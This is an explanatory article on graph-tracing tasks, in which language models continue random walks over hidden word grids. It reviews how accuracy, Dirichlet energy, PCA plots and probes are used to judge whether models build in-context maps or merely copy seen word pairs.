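# Graph-tracing tasks as tests of what language models build from their context

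## What a graph-tracing task is and what it is meant to test

A graph-tracing task is a test for language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting its next word. The experimenter arranges a set of words in a hidden network, moves from word to word along the links, and gives the model the list of words visited. The model has to continue the list with a word linked to the last one. Park, Lee and colleagues introduced the task in *ICLR* (2025), short for "In-Context Learning of Representations". They wanted to find out whether a model can learn a new structure only from the text it is given, and what changes inside the model when it does.

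The standard network is a square grid of unrelated words. Here is one with sixteen:

```
apple   bird    car     egg
sand    milk    house   mango
sun     plane   opera   box
math    code    phone   rock
```

Words that are side by side in the grid, or one directly above the other, are neighbours. A path from the top left might run "apple bird milk sand", going one step right, one down and one left. From "sand" the path can go on to "apple", "milk" or "sun", and a model does well if it puts most of its probability on those three words. The model receives only the string of words, often several hundred long, and never the grid.

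Of the three possible continuations, "apple" is the one that tests whether a model has worked out the grid. The path has not yet passed between "sand" and "apple" in either direction, so a model that only tracks which words have been adjacent has no basis for predicting it. A model that has worked out the grid could predict it, because the path has just followed three sides of a square and "apple" would complete the fourth. This difference fades as the list grows. The grid has only 24 links, and a path of several hundred steps will cross nearly all of them, after which a model can answer correctly from remembered pairs alone. Much of the later work on the task tries to get round this problem.

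### The terms

Mathematicians call such a network a graph, its points nodes, and its links edges. A random walk moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. Park and colleagues used a hexagonal grid and a ring as well as the square grid. For the ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of taking one continuous walk.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The vector's value at a given layer is the token's activation there. Attention heads are the components within a layer that carry information from one token to another. Transformer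 Circuits Thread, a series of publications on reverse-engineering these models, describes a simple one called the previous-token head, which copies information from each token into the next.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes any text. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from the text it is reading, while the weights stay the same. Graph tracing isolates in-context learning well because the experimenter reshuffles the words on the grid for each trial, so that particular graph cannot have been in the training data.

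### Where the task came from

Psychologists and neuroscientists ran versions of this experiment on people well before anyone tried it on a language model. Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, assigned pictures of twelve objects to the nodes of a graph and showed 23 people random walks over it, in twelve blocks of 133 pictures. Nobody told the participants that the order meant anything, and they had an unrelated task, pressing one of two buttons depending on whether a picture appeared normally or mirror-reversed.

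A day later, the participants saw seven of the twelve objects in random order in a brain scanner, and the researchers measured how the response to each picture varied with the picture just before it. A brain region responds less to a stimulus when a similar one precedes it, so the size of the drop indicates how similarly the region represents two objects. In the entorhinal cortex, an area known for its role in spatial navigation, the drop shrank as the number of links between the two objects on the graph grew. Garvert and colleagues used these pairwise signals to plot the objects in two dimensions, and the distances in the plot correlated with those on the graph at 0.65. No participant reported noticing any structure. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space*, a 2026 paper, cites several other studies in which hippocampal signals follow distance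 on a graph, so the finding does not depend only on these 23 people.

In the human experiment, the pictures in the scanner came in random order, so the preceding picture was no more likely than chance to be a neighbour. For the language-model version, Park and colleagues took activations from inside the walk, where the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a leftover trace of that word could be mistaken for a map of the graph.

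The other detail concerns the shape of the human map. Straight-line distances between the nodes did not account for it. Garvert and colleagues got a better account from a weighted sum over the states that might come next, of the kind

(I − γA)⁻¹ = I + γA + γ²A² + γ³A³ + …

A is the matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, the entries of Aⁿ count the paths of n steps between two nodes, and γ is a discount that makes longer paths count for less. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this sum the successor representation. For their main test, the researchers used a similar measure with no parameter to fit, the matrix exponential of A. So even in people, what looks like a map may be a record of what tends to follow what over several steps. This is a reason to be a little wary of treating "map" and "statistics of the sequence" as opposites.

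The task also has a philosophical source. Park and colleagues appeal to conceptual role semantics, which they trace to Gilbert Harman and Ned Block. It holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. In their example, a company announces a new product called "strawberry", and a reader of the announcement should stop thinking of fruit. In a graph walk, the only information about "apple" is which words appear next to it, and this conflicts with, or at least is unrelated to, what the model learned about apples in training. This is why the experimenters use ordinary words instead of nonsense syllables. If the activation for "apple" moves towards those for "bird" and "sand", the context must have moved it.

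The third source is research on board games. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Martin Wattenberg and others trained a network only on lists of moves from the game Othello, and found a fairly simple mapping from its activations to the state of the board. Others have since done similar work with chess, checkers and mazes. Those networks learned the game over the whole of their training. Wattenberg also co-wrote the graph-tracing paper, which extends this work to models that were pretrained on general text and are then given a structure that exists only in the prompt.

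Park and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and repeated them on several other Llama and Gemma models. They reported that the model's predictions improve as the walk gets longer, and that the average activations of the words shift until a plot of them resembles the hidden graph. They called the rearranged activations in-context representations. Other researchers soon used the task in their own studies. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) puts two competing graphs in one context, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the grid to compare small models that differ in how their layers were built up.

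### What would count as a world model

Graph-tracing tasks are part of a larger dispute about whether language models contain "world models", a phrase that researchers use for quite different things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offered a set of definitions in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* after watching heated conversations where it was unclear what people were arguing about.

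Their weakest definition asks only that a simple function can read the structure out of the network. Split the network into an early part f₁, which turns the input into activations, and a later part f₂, which turns activations into the output. Write α for the process by which a world w produces the input text, and φ(w) for a simplified description of that world. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, usually a linear one, such that

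g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

to a good approximation. In graph tracing, φ(w) could be the row and column of the current word, and g a linear readout from the residual stream. The restriction to simple functions matters, since an elaborate g could do all the work itself. Even a linear g is generous. Sixteen word vectors with thousands of components each are normally linearly independent, and then some linear function will send them to any sixteen positions one likes. A readout therefore has to prove itself on walks it was not fitted to.

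Li and colleagues add two conditions meant to exclude trivial cases. They did not write them for graph tracing, and both cause problems there. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read it from the raw input. But a table of which words appear next to each other in a long walk is nearly the graph itself, so whether in-context representations pass depends on whether tallying pairs counts as a simple operation, which is debatable. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function could read it from the output. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the four neighbours of a word in the middle of the grid, the average of those neighbours' positions is the position of the word itself (for words at the sides and corners, the average is pulled inwards). Correct predictions therefore already contain a map position, so finding one in the layers just before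 the output is not very surprising.

A stricter definition requires the structure to affect what the model does. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a network that Alec Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing it at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to graphs. They say a model has a world model if one can recover the graph from its activations and if interfering with those activations damages its predictions. Li and colleagues point out that an intervention at a single layer can have no effect even when the model uses the information, because several layers may write the same information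 into the residual stream.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead judge a model by how it adapts to new tasks. They repeatedly fit the model to small data sets whose answers depend only on the state of the supposed world, then check whether it gives matching answers to inputs that share a state and different answers to inputs that do not. One of their networks predicted planetary orbits very accurately, even in solar systems it had never met, but when they retrained it to output forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. Their Othello networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, and much less according to the board itself. The graph-tracing counterpart would be a model that has only a list of permitted successors for each word, with no information about distance or direction. Matsutani and colleagues, borrowing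 from an essay by Jacob Andreas, call this a lookup table and contrast it with a map, from which one could also compute the word two steps away.

Researchers disagree about where to look for evidence of a world model. Li and colleagues do not count perfect performance as proof, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table. Vafa and colleagues distrust readouts, because researchers can often decode several different structures from the same activations without learning which one the model uses. Both objections seem sound. Failure on a new task also does not refute a world model as Li and colleagues define it, since they require only a representation of the current state and set aside the ability to work out the effects of actions.

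### Three claims that can come apart

A graph-tracing study may claim that the model predicts valid steps on the graph, that the structure of its activations resembles the graph, or that the model uses that structure to make its predictions. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A model can predict valid steps in the graph without building an internal representation that mirrors it. Every pair of consecutive words in a walk is an edge of the graph, so the model can do this by following the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". Transformers are known to contain attention heads that together carry out this rule, and *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that these heads account for models' predictions on the task.

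Even if a model's activations mirror the graph, the model may not use that structure. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network whose activations have two parts, with a world model in one part and the output computed only from the other. In graph tracing, previous-token heads could produce the mirroring. If they add a little of the preceding word's representation to each word's own, then averaging over many occurrences blends each word's representation with those of its graph neighbours. Neighbouring words then end up close together whether or not any later computation uses their positions.

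In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) give the most careful vocabulary for claims that a model uses a representation. They call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can decode it but the response does not depend on it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it. They test for flexible deployability with a task they call adaptive world modelling, in which a model reads a walk and must then apply a new rule to the same grid, such as "answer with the word two steps down".

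On these definitions, a representation is deployable or inert only with respect to a particular context, so a model may use its map for one task and not for another, even on the same walk. If an experimenter disturbs the activations in the middle of a walk and the next-word predictions get worse, that is evidence that the model uses those activations to predict the next word. The same activations may still contribute nothing when the model has to find the word two steps down, and finding out whether they do requires a separate test with that question.

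## Building the walk and scoring the next word

An experimenter setting up a graph-tracing test has to choose a graph, the words to place on it, a way of turning it into text, and a way of scoring the answers. Studies differ on all four. Some of the differences hardly matter, but a few determine whether a model could score well by copying alone, so accuracies from different papers are often not comparable.

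### The graph

The 4-by-4 square grid of Park and colleagues remains the usual choice. Lepori and colleagues use straight lines and square grids, each with 16 or 25 words. Matsutani and colleagues add a 3-by-5 grid, a triangular grid and a torus. A triangular grid has an extra diagonal link across each square. A torus is a grid whose right edge joins its left and whose top joins its bottom, so it has no border. In a hexagonal grid, the words sit at the corners of honeycomb cells, and each has at most three neighbours.

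The table compares five of these shapes with sixteen words each. The last two columns give the probability that a random guess among the sixteen words is a neighbour of the current word. One counts all words equally, and the other weights each word by how often a walk visits it.

| Graph | Links | Neighbours per word | Chance, words equal | Chance, by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 1–2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
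| Ring | 16 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Square grid | 24 | 2–4 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Torus | 32 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Triangular grid | 33 | 2–6 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On the square grid, the four corner words have two neighbours, the eight along the sides have three, and the four in the middle have four. A long random walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours, so the middle words appear twice as often as the corner words. A model could therefore learn something about a word's position from its frequency alone. Frequency does not indicate position on a ring or torus, because every word has the same number of neighbours.

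The graph's shape also affects how fast a model learns it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Llama-3.1-8B needed less context to learn a 16-word ring than a 16-word grid. The researchers link this to the ring's shorter description, and argue that copying heads would show no such preference because they collect word pairs in the same way whatever the graph. That does not follow. The ring has 32 one-way steps (counting each link in both directions) and the grid has 48, so in a text of a given length each step on the ring recurs one and a half times as often. A mechanism that copies a pair only after several repetitions would therefore also learn the ring sooner.

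### The words

Most experimenters choose words that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. If the tokenizer splits a word in two, the model has to predict two tokens to name one node, and the word has two activations where the analysis needs one. The sixteen words in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* each form a single token when preceded by a space, and the text begins with a space so that the first word is tokenized like the rest.

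*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* starts with 250 nouns from 18 areas of meaning. From the nouns that are single tokens, it selects the 64 with the lowest token numbers, which are a rough guide to word frequency. It repeats the selection for each tokenizer, so the word lists can differ between the smaller and larger models.

Matsutani and colleagues use names of fruit, and when a name spans several tokens, they average the activations over its tokens. They also put a comma between the words. This slightly complicates the simplest copying explanation, because a previous-token head would pick up the comma before each word instead of the previous word.

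If the words already have an order, as the days of the week do, that order competes with the graph's. Even among unrelated words, some pairs are more likely than others in ordinary English, and an arrangement could by chance place several of these pairs side by side. Researchers reshuffle the words to address this. Lepori and colleagues test next-word prediction on 1,000 arrangements, and the depth-growth study draws a new one for each of 200 trials.

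### From graph to text

A continuous walk is the natural way to turn a grid into text, but it covers a ring slowly, taking n(n − 1)/2 steps on average to visit all n words, or 1,225 steps for a ring of 50. Random pairs of neighbours, which Park and colleagues used for their ring and Lepori and colleagues use for their lines, cover the graph much more evenly.

Copying is also less reliable on pairs. A copied successor is always valid in a walk, but in a list of pairs it is only sure to be valid if it came from within a pair. If nothing in the text separates the pairs, about half of the words that followed "apple" belong to the next pair, and most of those are not its neighbours. On a 16-word ring, a model that repeated past successors in proportion to their frequency would put only about 0.56 of its probability on valid words: 0.5 from genuine pairs, and 2/16 of the other half by chance. It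 could do better by favouring the most common successors, but simply repeating past ones would not give high accuracy.

The length of the walk matters at least as much. The induction-circuits study uses a walk of 1,400 words on the 4-by-4 grid, so each word appears about 88 times on average and each one-way step about 29 times. Matsutani and colleagues use walks of only 48 to 80 words. If the steps were independent draws, a walk of that length on the same grid would contain between 64% and 81% of the 48 one-way steps, and a model that had only memorised which words follow which would lack the rest. Lepori and colleagues set the length separately for each model and graph, choosing the one at which the activations best match the graph.

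Park and colleagues run one prompt for every word on the graph, each starting from a different word, because they average activations over the most recent 50 tokens and a single walk could easily miss a word in that stretch. Varying the starting word also keeps early accuracy from depending on whether the walk began in a corner. Sixteen walks over the same arrangement of words don't count as sixteen independent graphs. The depth-growth study properly accounts for this by averaging over the starting words within each trial and computing error bars across trials, each with its own arrangement.

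### Scoring the answer

Park and colleagues score the model by its rule-following accuracy, the total probability it gives to valid neighbours of the current word. If the walk has reached word w_t after t steps, then

accuracy at t = Σ p(w | w₁, …, w_t), summed over all neighbours w of w_t.

If the walk is at "sand" and a model gives the three neighbouring words probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it scores their sum, 0.7. The score doesn't depend on which of the three the walk visits next, and it shouldn't, because the next step is random.

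An even guess among the sixteen words scores 3/16, or 0.19, if one averages over the words. Weighting by visits gives

(4 × 2² + 8 × 3² + 4 × 4²) / 48 = 3.17 neighbours,

and 3.17/16 is 0.20. A language model begins below this level, since it spreads its probability over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. To reach 0.20 it only has to notice that the text keeps using the same sixteen words, so that part of the curve is no evidence of learning the graph.

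A model's accuracy could also plateau without the model learning individual links. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, every step moves between a black square and a white one. A model that had learned only which eight words alternate with which other eight would score 3.17/8, or about 0.40. That is twice the usual chance level but could still reflect very little knowledge of the grid.

Other studies score the answer as right or wrong. Lepori and colleagues accept any valid neighbour. Matsutani and colleagues, whose task has one correct answer, take the candidate word with the highest score and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Scoring only the candidates is more lenient, because a model that gave most of its probability to other words would score lower on rule-following accuracy but could still rank the sixteen words correctly.

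Park and colleagues also report Hit@1 and Hit@3 in an experiment that tries to make the model answer as if the walk had reached a different word. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the model's most probable token is a valid neighbour of that target word, and Hit@3 is the share in which at least one of the top three is. The chance baseline is much higher for Hit@3, because three different random guesses among the sixteen grid words include at least one neighbour 48% of the time. In Park and colleagues' control, which left the activations unchanged, Hit@1 was 0.17 and Hit@3 was 0.33 on the grid, and they were 0.20 and 0.50 on the ring.

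All of these scores share a weakness, because every link in the graph runs both ways and so the word just before the current one is always a valid answer. After "apple bird", a model can answer "apple" and get full marks. A model that always stepped back like this would score perfectly from the second word onwards without remembering anything else about the walk. Llama's accuracy climbs far too slowly for it to be doing this, but another model might, so a careful experimenter would also report accuracy with the word before the current one removed from the valid answers.

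A stricter measure is available. The depth-growth study includes a related test called RegBench, in which small models read strings that follow the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language. The researchers compare the model's predictions p with an even distribution q over the legal next symbols, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

The total variation distance (TVD) is 0 when p and q match exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model at "sand" puts all its probability on "apple". Its rule-following accuracy is 1, but its TVD is 2/3 because it gives no probability to "milk" or "sun". In graph tracing, TVD would distinguish a model that has learned all of a word's neighbours from one that has learned only a single successor.

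### How Llama's accuracy rises

Park and colleagues plotted rule-following accuracy against context length for Llama-3.1-8B on a 16-word grid, a 10-word ring and a 30-word honeycomb. In each case, accuracy begins to climb rapidly once the context reaches a certain length. The climb starts shortly after the minimum in Dirichlet energy, which they use to measure the distance between neighbouring words in the activations. The induction-circuits study reproduced the grid result with 16 walks and found accuracy of about 0.90 after about 1,000 tokens.

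Park and colleagues examined the climb in accuracy more closely on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. Accuracy hardly improved in the first phase, then rose quickly in the second. They fitted a straight line to each phase, with context length on a logarithmic scale, and took the point where the lines meet as the transition. On m-by-m grids, the transition came later as m grew, at a context length proportional to a fixed power of m. (An m-by-m grid has m² words, so the exponent is half as large if one counts words.) Honeycombs of different sizes behaved similarly.

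The researchers tentatively compare this transition to bond percolation, in which links are added at random between unconnected points. Small clusters form, and around a critical density of links a single cluster begins to take up much of the graph. The comparison appealed to them because, under their theory of the activations, a plot can show the graph's shape only after the model has found a large connected piece of it. They call the analogy loose. Their graphs are small, and they say a proper test of the scaling would need sizes that differ by at least a factor of a hundred.

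The percolation analogy has a further problem. A continuous walk never jumps, so the links it has crossed are always connected, and the text never contains separate clusters that could later join. Percolation could still describe what happens inside the model during a walk on a grid, but only if the model at first represents just some of the links in the text and recovers the missing connections later. It could also describe the experiments with random pairs, where the text does begin with scattered links.

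The two phases may also be partly due to the logarithmic scale. One example of a quantity that rises smoothly and levels off is 1 − e^(−l/τ), where l is the context length and τ a constant. It rises fastest at the start on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it is nearly flat at first and then steepens. Two lines fitted to that curve will meet somewhere near the bend. *Belief or Circuitry?* describes Llama's accuracy with a smooth S-shaped curve, which needs no break. A sharp corner would be more surprising than a bend, and telling them apart requires comparing the two-line fit with the smooth one.

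### Does the slow climb rule out copying?

Park and colleagues considered the possibility that the model was repeating neighbours it had already seen, and tested it with two memorisation baselines. The first assumes that the model answers perfectly if the current word has appeared before and scores zero otherwise. For n words drawn at random with replacement, the expected accuracy after l words is

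p₁(l) = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

The second baseline requires two earlier appearances, which means subtracting the probability of exactly one:

p₂(l) = p₁(l) − l · (1/n) · ((n − 1)/n)^(l − 1).

Neither curve fits Llama's accuracy on the 50-word ring or the 25-word grid. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, its accuracy is generally below both. Park and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the result and that the model is probably doing something more interesting.

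For the 4-by-4 grid (n = 16), the first formula gives 0.96 after 50 words, and the second gives 0.83. If we treat the steps as independent, about 98% of the 48 one-way steps have appeared at least once by 200 words. Llama takes about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90, far more than an ideal copier would need.

(The formulas are only approximate for a walk. On this grid a walk returns to the word it left two steps earlier a third of the time, so it repeats itself a lot at the start and takes longer to reach the remaining words. This is far too small an effect to account for the gap.)

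The comparison excludes only a copier that learns each pair perfectly after one or two sightings. Real attention heads are unlikely to work like that. They divide their attention among many earlier tokens, and the words they retrieve compete with the model's other predictions, which strongly disfavor sequences like "apple bird milk sand" in English text. A model that retrieves the right word but gives it only 60% of the probability scores 0.6 on rule-following accuracy.

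A simple calculation shows how slow such a copier could be. Suppose each earlier visit to the current word adds a fixed weight to the word that came next, while the model's ordinary expectations keep a constant weight c times as large. After l words on a graph of n words, the current word has had about l/n earlier visits, and the probability on valid neighbours is

(l/n) / (l/n + c) = l / (l + cn).

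With n = 16 and c = 7, this gives 0.31 after 50 words, 0.64 after 200 and 0.90 after 1,000. Because c was chosen to match Llama at 1,000 words, the match is no evidence that Llama works this way. But the formula uses only remembered successors, and it is as slow as Llama at the point where the ideal copier looked far too fast. A copier that needed to see the same pair several times would start even more slowly.

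The formula also produces a power law. Accuracy reaches one half when l = cn, so on an m-by-m grid the halfway point grows in proportion to m². We would therefore expect a later transition on larger graphs from weak copying as well as from percolation. The exact exponent, or a bend too sharp for this smooth curve, could be evidence against this particular copying model.

Some independent evidence suggests that copying in real models builds up over a long stretch of text. In the depth-growth study, researchers disabled the heads that scored highest on a test of copying and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. The damage grew with position in a 4,096-token text. Ordinary text offers more to copy as it goes on, so this doesn't directly measure how quickly a head learns a pair, but it fits badly with the idea that copying reaches its full effect after 50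 words.

Accuracy is evidence against copying only if the model does better than an ideal copier, by giving valid answers at words whose successors it has not yet seen. Even then, the experimenter would have to rule out that the model is stepping back to the previous word, which is also a valid answer on a first visit. A score below the ideal copier's could come from either an imperfect copier or a model that slowly works out the grid.

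### The task as a benchmark

The depth-growth study compares three kinds of model. A standard dense model has separate weights for every layer and trains at full depth throughout. A grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly gains copies of four layers from the middle of the stack until it reaches full depth, and the copies can change independently. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once each time it processes a text. In the largest comparison, labeled 3B for the dense model's roughly three billion weights, all three models have an effective depth of 36 layers, but the looped model has only 28 distinct layers. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

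The graph-tracing test uses 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 grids. Its walks are as long as the models can process, 2,048 tokens for the smaller models and 4,096 for the largest. The test uses the same 200 trials for all models of the same size. The score is rule-following accuracy over the whole vocabulary. Guessing evenly among a grid's words would score about 0.30 on the smaller grid, which has nine words, and 0.19 on the larger, which has sixteen.

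Instead of using Park and colleagues' formulas, the researchers draw two reference lines by counting on the walks themselves, which avoids assuming that the steps are independent. The first line gives the fraction of positions at which the current word has already appeared with a word after it, and the second gives the fraction at which this has happened at least twice. The researchers also interpret the lines more cautiously, saying that they mark when copying becomes possible and are not upper limits on what a model could learn. This reading is right, since a model could rise above the lines by inferring a link it had not seen, or by stepping back to the previous word.

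Graph tracing is a supplementary test in the study, and the conclusions rest on other evidence. Grown and looped models improved more than the dense model between the early and late parts of a text. The looped 3B model still predicted ordinary text less well than the dense model overall, while the grown model overtook the dense model after about 1,000 tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model was about 7 percentage points ahead of the dense model when the prompt contained eight worked examples. Both grown and looped models also did better at predicting the unfamiliar languages in RegBench. Of these tests, RegBench is the closest to graph tracing, but the models used for it were small and trained specifically for that task.

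The study also found that, in the grown 3B model, ten of the twelve heads that scored highest on the copying test descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network, because duplicating layers had duplicated the copying heads in them. When the researchers disabled enough of the strongest copying heads, the grown and looped models got worse at learning from examples and predicting later words by a larger margin than the dense model did.

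When graph tracing is used as a benchmark, rule-following accuracy cannot distinguish better copying from a better grasp of the grid. If a grown model scored higher than a dense one on the grid, better copying would be an obvious explanation. The comparison between architectures also rests on one training run per model. Averaging over 200 word arrangements gives a precise score for that run, but another run with a different random start might score differently, and the error bars do not include that variation.

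## Measuring whether activations mirror the graph

Next-word accuracy is not enough to determine whether a model has formed anything like a map, so researchers also look at its activations. They record the residual stream while the model reads a walk, reduce the recordings to one point per word, and compare the arrangement of the points with the graph. The several methods for making this comparison can give sharply conflicting results for the same activations.

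### One point for each word

Park and colleagues pick a layer and average each word's activations there over the last 50 tokens of each prompt, pooling all the prompts, to get one class-mean activation per word. Averaging should cancel anything specific to a single occurrence, such as its position in the text or the preceding word. With 16 prompts and a 16-word grid, each average includes about 50 activations.

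Other researchers average differently. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* averages over the last 200 positions, which include about 12 occurrences of each word per walk. jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), objects that a fixed window gives some words more occurrences than others, and instead averages the last four occurrences of each word. The plots became more stable, but four occurrences are few for averaging out the influence of the preceding word. A word in the middle of the grid has four neighbours, and if we treat the occurrences as independent, there is a 9% chance that each of the four follows a different neighbour. Usually some neighbours appear more than once and others not at all, so the average still reflects the preceding words unevenly.

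The result also depends on the layer. Early layers still reflect ordinary meaning. In one of Park and colleagues' rings, "apple" and "orange" sat on opposite sides, but their activations were close together at layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers and nearly opposite around layer 26. The grid was clearest in the deeper layers, but the best layer for a ring varied. In four other models, they show the grid at the last layer and the ring at layers 14, 10, 16 and 20. Choosing a layer because the graph is visible there is fine for an illustration, but it will inflate any measurement made on the same walks. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of word arrangements and measure on another.

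### Plotting the points

The sixteen averages are points in a 4,096-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two of these directions, called principal components, gives the two-dimensional picture that preserves the most spread. PCA does not use the graph, so if a grid appears in the plot, it did not come from fitting the points to the graph.

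Park and colleagues saw grids, rings and honeycombs appear in these plots as the context grew. The grids were uneven, with wider gaps between words in the middle than near the border. The researchers attribute this to the walk, which visits the middle words more often.

A clean plot can mislead because it leaves out most of the dimensions. Sixteen points vary in at most fifteen independent directions. If the words were unrelated, each direction would hold about a fifteenth of the variance (the average squared distance from the centre), so a plot of two directions would show about 13% of it.

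Suppose that 95% of the variance comes from the words themselves, with every pair of words equally far apart, and the other 5% is a flat grid in two separate directions. PCA would still find the grid, because its two patterns have slightly more variance than any others. The plot would show a perfect 4-by-4 grid but capture only 18% of the variance. A reader can't distinguish this faint grid from activations that contain little besides a grid unless the axes give that percentage. Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA plots can mislead, and they support theirs with a numerical measure.

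### Dirichlet energy

The measure is Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the class means of linked words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all links between words i and j.

Here h_i is the class mean for word i. The energy falls when neighbours on the graph move closer together in the activations. But it also falls when all the words move closer together, and it reaches zero when every word has the same vector. Park and colleagues call this the trivial solution.

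They argue that it does not occur in their results, because the points in the plots are distinct and the model predicts well. The plots are weak evidence, because a plot scaled to fit its points looks the same however tightly they are bunched. The words could have moved a good deal closer together without anyone noticing.

Dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, linked or not, fixes this. The normalised energy does not change if all the distances shrink by the same factor. A complete collapse makes it 0/0, so this trivial solution no longer gets a good score. Lepori et al. and Matsutani et al. report the normalised energy, and Park et al. use it when they compare models.

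Normalised energy should be compared with its average when the words are shuffled over the nodes at random. That average is the number of links divided by the number of pairs of nodes, whatever the activations are. It is 24/120, or 0.20, for a 4-by-4 grid and 10/45, or 0.22, for a 10-word ring. For a 16-word line it is only 0.13, so a score that would be quite low for the grid could be no better than chance for the line. The lowest possible value on the 4-by-4 grid is 0.037, and a flat, evenly spaced map scores just above that.

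Park and colleagues also tried standardising the activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the distances, so only the division can change them. The resulting curves were similar but noisier, especially for rings. One would expect this if each component is divided by its own standard deviation, because components that hardly vary then count as much as those that encode the graph.

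*Belief or Circuitry?* uses another variant of the energy, which weights each word by its number of neighbours. A lower score is supposed to mean a better match, and a 16-word ring with no structure in the activations would score about 1.07. Llama's score rose slightly, from 0.785 at a short context to 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens, although the ring had become much clearer in the plot. The increase is small compared with the reported spread, so the fairest reading is that the score did not change. It therefore does not support the paper's statement that geometry and behaviour "move together". The plot and the score may differ because PCA can show a ring that makes up a small part of the variance, whereas the energy counts all of it.

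### Distance correlation and the adjacency probe

Energy compares linked pairs with all pairs, so it does not distinguish words two steps apart from words on opposite sides of the graph. Lepori and colleagues therefore also compute a distance correlation (different from the statistic of the same name). Across all pairs of words, they correlate the straight-line distance between the class means with the number of steps between the words on the grid. Because straight lines can run diagonally across the grid and steps cannot, even a perfect flat map of the 4-by-4 grid scores 0.96 rather than 1.

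Matsutani and colleagues train an adjacency probe. A matrix W projects each class mean h onto a few coordinates z, and the probe gives each pair of words u and v a probability of being linked:

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is an adjustable offset. The probe assigns a higher probability to a link when the two words are closer after projection. It uses two coordinates for the flat grids and four for the torus, whose two directions each form a circle and so need two coordinates. The researchers fitted the probe to 500 samples and set aside others to test it.

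They score the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In Qwen3 models, the probe scored clearly above 0.5 on all five graphs. When the researchers replaced the activations with random numbers, it scored about 0.5.

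That control shows that the probe cannot recover a graph from noise, but it is a weak test. If previous-token heads blend neighbouring words, even a random projection would score above 0.5, so a probe can succeed without the model having computed any coordinates. The same blending also affects energy and distance correlation.

The next table compares the measures on four imaginary arrangements of a 4-by-4 grid. In the second, all the words in the top two rows share one point and those in the bottom two share another. The third is the faint map described above. The AUROC here uses the original distances, without training a projection first.

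| Arrangement | Normalised energy | Distance correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words placed at random (average) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two clumps | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Faint map, 5% of variance | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Flat map only | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The two clumps come close to the lowest possible energy, although they contain no information about columns and very little about rows. The faint map contains all the row and column information but barely lowers the energy. A study that reports only energy could therefore miss a real map or mistake a crude split for one. Distance correlation and AUROC are less prone to both errors, but they don't measure how much of the activations the map takes up. Measuring that requires the energy or the share of variance.

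### Energy falls before accuracy rises

Llama's accuracy starts to rise rapidly shortly after the energy reaches its minimum, and Park and colleagues found the same order in the other Llama and Gemma models they tried. They take this to mean that the model must learn the structure before it can make valid predictions.

The order is weak evidence that the map causes the predictions. It fits the idea that the model needs the map to predict, and accuracy rising first would have counted against that idea, but the two curves differ in sensitivity. Energy is computed from averages over many activations, which can reveal a slight regularity early. Accuracy stays low until the valid words become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary. If one process gradually strengthened both the geometry and the predictions, the geometry could easily show up first.

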